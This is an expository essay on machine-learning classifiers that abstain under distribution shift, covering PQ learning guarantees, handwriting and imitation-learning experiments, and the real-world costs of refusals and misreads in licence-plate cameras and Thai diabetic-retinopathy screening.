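For intervals, with 10,000 examples of each kind and δ at 0.05, ε* is about 13%, so the guarantee allows errors on as many as 26% of new inputs. With a million examples of each kind, ε* falls to about 1.5% and the limit on errors to about 3.1%. These are worst-case limits, and actual results may be much better.

Apart from a logarithmic factor, ε* shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), whereas ordinary learning without a change of distribution achieves d/n. Halving ε* therefore takes about four times as much data instead of twice as much. No algorithm can improve on this rate in general, because for some classes of rules and some pairs of distributions, every learner's expected total of errors and refusals is at least a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled inputs.

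Although the definition puts no fixed limit on refusals among new inputs, they cannot exceed

refusals on P + distance between P and Q.

The distance here is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If 90% of new photographs come from the same distribution as the training set and 10% show something entirely different, the distance is 0.1, and a classifier that declines 3% of familiar photographs will decline at most 13% of the new ones.

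A second limit is tighter when the only change is that some familiar inputs become more common. Suppose night photographs make up 2% of the training distribution and 60% of the new one, but each kind of photograph looks the same as before. The distance between the distributions is 0.58, so the first limit is almost useless. But no kind of photograph is more than 30 times as common as before, so refusals can be at most 30 times as frequent. If the reader declines 1% of photographs from the training distribution, it will decline at most 30% of the new ones.

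### The test on handwritten letters

Goldwasser's team tested a simplified method on handwriting. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters: a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t. One test set contained 48,000 images, half of them new lower-case examples and half capitals of the same eight letters. Reading A as "a" counted as correct, but nothing in the training data showed that the two shapes were the same letter.

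The team built a second test set to simulate an attack. For each letter, they found one image that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies of it, changing one pixel in each copy by at most 4 brightness levels out of 256. They mixed these copies with an equal number of ordinary lower-case images.

To decide what to decline, the team trained a second program to distinguish the training images from the new mixture, and declined the images it most clearly classified as new. This is the simplest form of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that does not use labels and works with more than two classes. On ordinary lower-case letters, the two classifiers, a small neural network and a random forest, had error rates of 1.3% and 3.6%, respectively. The team reports the results with abstention as curves, which show that a suitable threshold gave few refusals on familiar letters and few errors on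 both test sets.

For comparison, they also ran SelectiveNet, which learns when to decline from the training data alone.

| Test images | Declined | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-case letters | 21.1% | 0.02% |
| Lower-case letters and capitals | 45.9% | 0.8% |
| Lower-case letters and repeated errors | 24.0% | 76.8% |

SelectiveNet did well on the capitals. If it declined lower-case letters at the same rate in the mixture, it declined about 71% of the capitals. It failed on the repeated errors because it could not detect the arrival of thousands of almost identical images. The 76.8% error rate probably covers only the repeated images. Half of that test set was ordinary letters, which SelectiveNet almost never misread, so errors could make up at most about half of its answers to the whole set.

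Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, added an experiment in which classifiers learned to tell even digits from odd ones using only 0 to 5, and were then tested on all ten digits. URejectron again balanced errors and refusals better than SelectiveNet. However, URejectron was given 20,000 unlabelled images from the new mixture, which SelectiveNet could not use, so both experiments mainly show the value of seeing the new inputs in advance.

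### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee requires the true rule to be among the candidates, which is seldom exactly the case. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best candidate is wrong 2% of the time on both familiar and new inputs, no learner can guarantee that the refusal rate on familiar inputs and the error rate on new ones are both below 5%. In general, the limit is √(η/8), where η is the best candidate's error rate. Inputs that belong to none of the available classes cause a similar problem. If every rule that fits the training digits classifies a round doorbell as a zero, the rules agree and the classifier answers "0" instead of declining.

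The guarantee also requires the true rule to stay the same. In the Cairo example, all the rules that fit the British training set classify the oval as a zero, so the reader answers wrongly instead of declining. The team notes that a classifier for illegal images would have the same problem if the law changed.

The guarantee can hold and still be useless. If the new photographs have no overlap with the training set, the distance between the two distributions is 1, and the classifier may decline every photograph without violating the guarantee. The operator would avoid wrong answers but would need another way to read the numbers.

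A classifier can also decline some groups of people more often than others. Suppose a face classifier declines half the members of a group that makes up a tenth of its users, and 1% of everyone else. Its overall refusal rate is only 5.9%, which doesn't show the disparity. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs that classify gender from photographs were very inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their makers had trained them mostly on light-skinned ones. Goldwasser and her colleagues warn against using PQ learning in such cases. They recommend collecting more varied training data, even at greater expense, or sometimes not using machine learning at all.

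### Putting a price on refusals

Kalai and Kanade replaced the two separate limits with a fixed penalty for each refusal, as in Chow's rule. Any rule that fits the training data could be the true one, so their method chooses the refusals that minimize the highest total penalty for errors and refusals under any of these rules.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a refusal. The training data contain no 7s, and 60 new marks fall in 60 different gaps between the training examples. The true interval could contain any one of these marks but not two. Answering "not a 7" for all of them therefore risks a penalty of 1, while declining them all gives a penalty of 6, so the method answers. If the 60 marks all fall in the same gap, one interval could contain them all. Answering then risks a penalty of 60, so the method declines.

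If α is the cost of a refusal, the average cost per new input is at most

α × distance between P and Q + 2d × log₂(3n) ÷ n.

For intervals, with 10,000 examples of each kind, a distance of 0.1 and a loss of 0.1 per refusal, this comes to about 0.016. That is much lower than Rejectron's limits for the same amount of data, and the second term shrinks at the rate d/n. This is consistent with the lower bound of order √(d/n), because that bound applies to the sum of refusals on familiar inputs and errors on new ones, while Kalai and Kanade minimize the loss on new inputs alone. Their limit applies to the average loss over possible samples, so the loss for an unlucky sample can be higher.

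### Rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron and the method of Kalai and Kanade both rely on finding the rule with the fewest errors on a set of labelled data, which can take an impractical amount of time even for simple classes of rules. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) made the task easier by letting the learner reject the entire set of new inputs. If the learner accepts the set, its classifier must have a low error rate there, whatever the new distribution is. If the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner must accept them with high probability.

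One of their methods checks whether each measurement has nearly the same average in the training inputs and the new ones, then does the same for products of two measurements, three, and so on up to a chosen number of factors. If all the averages are close, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on the averages already checked. A polynomial that is close to the true rule on the training inputs will therefore be close on the new ones.

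Another method uses disagreement directly. It locates the boundary between the classes as precisely as the training data allow, then rejects the whole set of new inputs if too many fall where the boundary is still uncertain. This works for flat boundaries through the centre of the data. When the boundary is far from the centre, almost all training examples have the same label, and the learner would need exponentially many examples to find the boundary, so the team combines the two methods.

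These learners may reject a set because of a very small change. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, developed versions that accept moderate changes. Their algorithm repeatedly looks for regions where almost all the new inputs are outliers and removes the inputs in those regions. The same approach gives PQ learners that can decline individual inputs without the impractical search, though only for simple classes of rules and standard training distributions such as the bell curve. Even these learners can be slow. For a single flat boundary with noisy labels, the PQ learner's running time grows as the number of measurements raised to a power of about 1/ε⁴, which is about 10,000 when ε is 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

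### What carries over to deep networks

Rejectron usually guarantees nothing for a large network. Suppose a network has a VC dimension of one million, which is low for a network with many millions of weights, and is trained on 50 million labelled photographs. The formula gives an ε* of about 170%. Because the training labels barely constrain such a flexible network on other inputs, Rejectron could find a rival in its first round that disagrees with the classifier on every new photograph, including those that resemble the training photographs, and would decline them all.

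*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithms that learn neural networks and may reject a whole test set. The networks predict a number instead of a class. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth units, the running time grows only polynomially if the training inputs meet certain conditions. For more general networks, it can grow exponentially with the number of units in the first layer. With 100 such units, three layers and a tolerance of 0.1, the published upper bound on running time is roughly 2 to the power of 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithms also fit their own polynomial-based model to the data, so they cannot certify a network already trained in the usual way.

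Engineers can approximate the idea by training a few rival programs and declining where they disagree. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, applied this to programs that imitate an expert's actions, such as one that learned to drive on dry roads and has to drive in a blizzard. The program learns from demonstrations in one environment and also receives recordings from another, which show the situations the expert encountered but not what the expert did. In the simplest version, it acts while a few rival programs agree with it and stops at the first disagreement.

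If the expert's behaviour is among the candidates, the exact algorithm is guaranteed to stop rarely in the familiar environment and to do only slightly worse than the expert before it stops in the new one. The number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the length of the task, whereas it would if the program applied Rejectron separately at every step.

The experiments used an approximation without this guarantee. Each program learned from 30 demonstrations and handed control to the expert when it stopped. In the new environment, a program that never stops performed worse than the expert, and the table shows how much of that gap the handovers closed.

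| Task | What changed | Gap closed | Familiar episodes with a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

These figures include the expert's performance after taking over, so a program that handed over at the first step of every new episode would close the whole gap. They measure whether the program handed over in time, not how much it could do alone. The method does not limit how often the program stops in the new environment, and it assumes an expert is always available and can be called without penalty.

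How the researchers chose the committee mattered less than the theory might suggest. On the pendulum, their method closed 99.8% of the gap, compared with 73% for a committee picked at random from the same rivals. On the other four tasks, the difference was within the noise. It mattered more whether the rivals could disagree at all. On the walker, rivals trained to contradict the program on the new recordings closed 51% of the gap, while retrained copies closed 16%. In an easier version of Freeway, the expert took the same action in every training situation, so the copies all learned that action and the program never stopped.

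The method also failed when the walker was shoved once at the start of an episode. The walker's later positions resembled those in training, so the committee's output gave no useful warning of the danger, and the method closed none of the gap.

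## What happens to the cases a classifier refuses or gets wrong

In the last experiments, a program that stopped could hand over to an expert who was always available and cost nothing. Few real systems have such an expert. When a house-number or license-plate reader declines to answer, someone has to look at the image, a camera has to take another, or the operator has to drop the case.

### The price of a refusal

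Chow's rule uses the cost of declining, which depends on what happens to the declined case. The delivery firm's 90% threshold was based on a £5 cost per error and a 50p fee for a person to read each declined photograph, with no allowance for that person's mistakes. But declined photographs tend to be hard to read. If the person gets one in ten wrong, declining costs £1 on average (50p plus a tenth of £5), and the threshold drops to 80%.

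The firm could instead wait for another photograph. Suppose a new one costs 10p to process and settles the number 70% of the time, and the person handles the rest at £1 each. The average cost is then 10p plus 30% of £1, or 40p. The firm could also leave the number off the map, which might waste £1.50 of a driver's time.

| After a refusal | Average cost | Answer if the chance of being right is at least |
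|---|---|---|
| A person reads the photograph | £1.00 | 80% |
| A new photograph, then a person if needed | £0.40 | 92% |
| The firm leaves the number out | £1.50 | 70% |

Taking a new photograph is the easiest option here, but it helps only if whatever blocked the first view is gone. A parked van will probably have left by the next visit, but ivy over the gatepost will still be there.

Dropping the case makes most sense when the answer would lead to a penalty. A council that ignores an unreadable plate in a bus lane gives up one £60 penalty. A police force that ignores an unreadable plate might miss a stolen car, so it has more reason to pay someone to check the image.

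### Why most alerts can be misreads

Police in Roseville, California, reviewed the alerts that Flock's cameras sent them in 2023 and 2024 about stolen cars and cars linked to felonies. They found that 1,011 of the 1,427 alerts, or 71%, were misreads. The other 416 were correct matches.

The review covered only alerts, and most readings never cause one, so the remaining 29% is not the share of all plates that the cameras read correctly. *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* (Hughes, 2026) treats it as that share. A camera that reads most plates correctly can still produce mostly false alerts, because wanted cars are so rare.

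Suppose 100,000 plates pass a camera and ten of them are on the hot list. The reader misreads 7% of plates, and each misread has a 0.25% chance of matching some entry on the list by accident. Then

false alerts = 99,990 × 0.07 × 0.0025 ≈ 17,

true alerts = 10 × 0.93 ≈ 9.

About 65% of the alerts are misreads, although 93% of the readings are right. If only eight of the cars were wanted, 70% of the alerts would be misreads, close to Roseville's figure.

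The 7% comes from Flock's claim, reported by the Institute for Justice, that its cameras read 93 of every 100 plates correctly. The other numbers are invented. Flock's claims have ranged from 93% to 99%, according to Hughes. Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026) quotes a figure for individual characters instead of whole plates, more than 96% in the best conditions. If a camera read exactly 96% of characters correctly and its errors were independent, it would read only about 75% of seven-character plates correctly. The choice of figure makes a large difference to the alerts.

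| Plates read correctly | False alerts | True alerts | Misreads among alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 9.9 | 20% |
| 93% | 17 | 9.3 | 65% |
| 75% | 62 | 7.5 | 89% |

The chance of an accidental match also matters, and police partly control it. A plate reported stolen at the far end of California adds very few true alerts in Roseville, but it gives misreads another entry to match. The Institute for Justice reports that some officers enter several variations of one plate, partly to allow for recognition errors. Each variation is another entry that a misread can match, and it may be another driver's real plate. Allowing partial matches, like the one that led to the Range Rover stops, also makes accidental matches more likely.

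Some drivers' plates are misread repeatedly, but the calculation treats each misread as independent. TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026) reports that Roseville's cameras read the 9 on one driver's plate as an 8 at least six times, and that a police supervisor joked about having memorized the plate. Another photograph from the same camera would probably not have helped this driver.

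False alerts are far more common when a system looks for plates that are *not* on a list, as in a car park for permit holders. If 100,000 permit holders drive in and the reader misreads 7% of their plates, nearly all of those 7,000 cars will appear to lack permits. *EN-Feature Notes* from Genetec, which sells plate readers, warns that this kind of enforcement is especially prone to errors when the reader mistakes lettering, road signs or fences for plates. A system checking a police hot list would discard almost all such readings because they match nothing on the list.

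### Flock's explanation for Roseville

Flock attributes the misreads partly to an unusual installation. Roseville asked for cameras that photograph only the backs of vehicles, to avoid recording faces. Carscoops' *This City’s AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* reports that Flock also cited older hardware and cameras placed higher and farther from traffic than it usually recommends.

This amounts to a claim of covariate shift, which is plausible for the distance and the hardware because both can leave fewer pixels for each character. The rear view is a weaker explanation, because some states, including Arkansas, issue only rear plates, and a plate reader sold there has to be able to read them.

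The 71% figure does not show whether Roseville's unusual installation made misreads more common, because in the constructed example a plate reader with Flock's advertised accuracy of 93% produces almost as high a share of false alerts without one. A fair test would compare the misread rate for all passing plates in Roseville with the rate at a standard site. Flock says that Roseville's cameras have improved significantly, but the police dispute this, according to Techdirt.

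Even if the explanation is right, it does not excuse Flock much. A camera's height is known when it is installed, so Flock could have tested the reader on a few hundred labelled photographs from the new position and raised its threshold there if necessary.

The review also doesn't cover wanted cars that the cameras missed. In the example, the reader misreads an average of 0.7 of the ten wanted plates, and those misreads trigger no alert. Roseville police complained about such failures too. A Flock product manager replied that he was working on software to identify missed cars automatically, so the company would not have to hear about them from customers.

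### Two ways of checking a plate

The Roseville Police Department says none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. Its rules require a dispatcher to compare the photograph with the hot-list entry and ask the agency that made the entry whether the plate is still wanted. If officers then find the car, they have to read the physical plate and confirm it aloud with the dispatcher. California does not require officers to verify alerts, according to TechSpot, so the department chose to require these checks.

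The steps catch different mistakes. Comparing the photograph with the entry catches a misread that a person can see, and the call to the other agency can catch an outdated entry. Reading the plate on the car catches a misread caused by a bad photograph, because it does not rely on the photograph. If two independent checks each missed 5% of misreads, two or three of the 1,011 would get past both.

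An officer in Sherwood, Arkansas, also checked a camera's alert but misread the plate. On February 11, 2026, a Flock camera flagged the plate on a black Chevrolet Tahoe as stolen. The plate was APX55X, but Officer Seth Kinkade wrote in his incident report, which Carscoops obtained, that he had confirmed the picture and seen the plate as APX55Y. Carscoops reported that police ordered a couple out of the car at gunpoint and handcuffed them both while their six-week-old baby sat in the back.

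Kinkade told one of them that a raised and broken plate frame had most likely obstructed the plate. If so, his check could have failed for the same reason the camera's did, because an X with its lower half hidden looks much like a Y. Looking at the same picture again could not reveal the hidden half, but looking at the plate itself from another angle might have. The passages Carscoops quotes from the report don't mention anyone doing that before the stop.

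The Sherwood Police Department (2026) said a month later that the officer had only just finished training and had since received more. It was still finalizing its written policy, although the first cameras had started operating in January 2023. It also knew of no earlier stop that its officers had based solely on Flock's information.

A check can also catch an error without changing what happens next. After a Flock alert in Gunnison, Colorado, a dispatcher twice found that the car was not stolen, but an officer still stopped the mother and two teenagers in it at gunpoint, according to Focal News' *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026). The department later apologized and stopped responding to Flock alerts.

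### What mistakes cost the people stopped

The Institute for Justice, which is suing San Jose and Norfolk over their plate readers on behalf of residents, first analysed 27 cases. In nearly two-thirds of them, officers pointed guns at innocent people before noticing the mistake. The proportion is probably lower for wrongful stops in general, since a stop at gunpoint is more likely to make the news. The longer list of 37 includes Roseville's misread alerts as one entry, so not every entry is a wrongful stop.

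Oak Park, Illinois, is the only place the institute found that regularly published figures on errors. In a typical reporting period, police released the driver because of a problem with the data in a third or more of the traffic stops that followed a Flock alert. Oak Park ended its contract in August 2025.

The longest detentions on the list came from errors other than misread characters. A passenger in San Diego spent nearly a month in jail after police searched for a red Alfa Romeo by its appearance, without a plate number, and found a different one that had been five miles from the crime. A doctoral student in Atlanta spent 30 days in jail after police using Flock cameras misidentified him as a suspect in a shooting. By comparison, a driver in Toledo, Ohio, spent several hours in jail after a camera read a 7 as a 2.

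Anyone can catch a misread in seconds by comparing the plate with the hot-list entry. If police are looking for a red Alfa Romeo and never had a plate number, they need another way to check whether they have the right car, such as establishing where it was at the time of the crime.

### Whether officers see a confidence score

According to its chief executive, Flock Safety withholds alerts that are based on doubtful readings. The company wrote in August 2026 that every reading carries a confidence score, but neither that statement nor its *License Plate Reader Policy*, dated November 2025, describes a score on the alerts it sends.

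Another agency's instructions suggest a similar arrangement. LCSO's *General Knowledge*, a help page for officers, lists four responses to an alert: "correct read", "wrong state", "incorrect read" and "dismiss". None of them involves a score, and none is meant for a correct reading of an outdated entry.

Plate readers therefore appear to use confidence to decide whether to send an alert, usually without showing officers the confidence level. If Flock already had its filter in 2023 and 2024, Roseville's 1,011 misreads all passed through it.

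Showing officers the score might not help much and could mislead them. After filtering, nearly every alert would have a high score, and an officer who saw "97%" might take it as the chance that the car was stolen. In the example with 100,000 plates, that chance is about 35%, because 9 of 26 alerts are real. It would be more useful to tell officers that only 29% of alerts in Roseville were correct matches.

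### Whether people catch the errors

Research gives reason to doubt that telling people to check a classifier's answers is enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

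Kinkade may have made the same kind of mistake, since the alert had told him which plate to expect before he looked at the picture. One photograph of a broken frame cannot show whether the suggestion influenced him, but the experiment makes it reasonable to suspect that it did.

Rare errors are also easier to miss. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of the target objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Checking plates is a different task, so the figures may not carry over. If the effect does carry over, it helped Roseville's dispatchers to know from experience that most alerts were wrong. A more accurate plate reader would send them fewer misreads, but they might miss a larger share of those.

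Suppose dispatchers miss 2% of misreads when 71% of alerts are wrong, and 20% when 5% are wrong. Out of 1,000 alerts, they would miss about 14 misreads in the first case and 10 in the second, so most of the benefit of the better reader would be lost.

How a system presents a refusal can also affect the person's answer. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) studied people who looked for animals in wildlife photographs that an AI system had declined to classify. They did better when they were told that the system had declined but did not see its guess. A police force could similarly have the dispatcher type out the plate from the photograph before seeing the hot-list entry, then have a computer compare the two.

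Adding a person does not guarantee a better result. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse when the AI was better. This favours sending a person a plate with mud on one character, because people may read it better than software does. A photograph too blurred for anyone to read should probably not be passed on.

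People also need time to check each alert. Roseville's 1,427 alerts averaged about two a day. Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts* reports that Oakland's Flock cameras produced more than 1.09 million in 2025, or about 3,000 a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 36,000 hours a year, or full-time work for about 20 people. Oakland police left certain stolen-vehicle alerts switched off because they lacked the staff to respond. Switching off alerts is also a form of abstention, but a poor one, because it drops the most certain matches along with the doubtful ones.

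### Too many refusals in Thai clinics

A classifier that declines very readily can make a service worse. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed this in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness if untreated. In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's system was meant to answer within minutes.

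In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs because of poor quality. Many clinics had no room that nurses could properly darken, so pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim. The system had a strict standard for image quality to reduce wrong answers, and it sometimes rejected photographs that nurses thought were readable.

When the classifier rejected a patient's photograph, the study's rules required the patient to see a specialist, often at a distant hospital on another day. Before the study, a specialist would have looked at the same photograph remotely. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they expected the trip to be needless.

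If a system rejects the photographs of 210 out of 1,000 patients, and one in ten of those 210 needs treatment, the other 189 travel unnecessarily. A slightly blurred photograph could therefore make a patient lose a day's work, even though the usual measure doesn't count the rejection as an error.

During the study, Google changed the rule so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs together with the patient's medical records, and patients travelled only if that review showed a need. If specialists could settle two-thirds of the 210 cases this way, 70 patients would travel instead of 210, with no change to the classifier or its threshold.

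*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports a later trial that analysed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who reviewed the images. Both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without such disease. The programme still referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist, for reasons including signs of disease, poor eyesight and unusable photographs. Although the system was accurate on readable images, the programme therefore still needed a plan for patients without them.

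### Unequal refusals

The earlier face classifier example showed that an overall refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Abstention can also widen the accuracy gap between groups among the people who do get an answer. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect on several image and text datasets. As the threshold rose, average accuracy improved, but some groups gained less than others, and accuracy for some groups fell.

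In one of their tests, a classifier sorted photographs of celebrities by whether the person had blond hair. Few of the blond people in the training set were men, so the classifier could use a person's apparent gender as a shortcut. It was often confidently wrong about blond men. A confidence threshold removes the least confident answers first, so it can miss these errors.

The effect follows from how the scores are distributed. An answer's margin is the classifier's confidence, counted as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 1 for a large group, A, and −0.25 for a small group, B, which makes up a tenth of the inputs. The classifier declines to answer whenever its confidence is below 1.

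| | Accuracy with no refusals | Coverage with refusals | Accuracy with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Group B | 40% | 33% | 32% |
| Everyone | 80% | 50% | 91% |

The threshold is a success by the figures in the bottom row, but it withholds two-thirds of the answers for group B and makes the rest less reliable, because more of that group's confident answers are wrong than right. Jones and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and many similar shapes, raising the threshold improves a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and reduces it if it starts below 50%.

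A single threshold therefore cannot repair a classifier that mostly fails on some group. Jones and colleagues got better results when they first trained the classifier to do well on the group it handled worst. Its accuracy was then similar across groups when it answered every example, and abstention improved accuracy for each group. This training requires a group label for each example, which a developer may not have.

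Even equal refusal rates would not burden patients equally. When the system rejects a photograph, a patient who lives next to a hospital loses an hour, while one from a remote village may lose a day. Under Chow's rule, refusing the second patient carries a larger penalty. That is a reason to offer a remote review or a second photograph in the village first, rather than simply accept a less certain answer.
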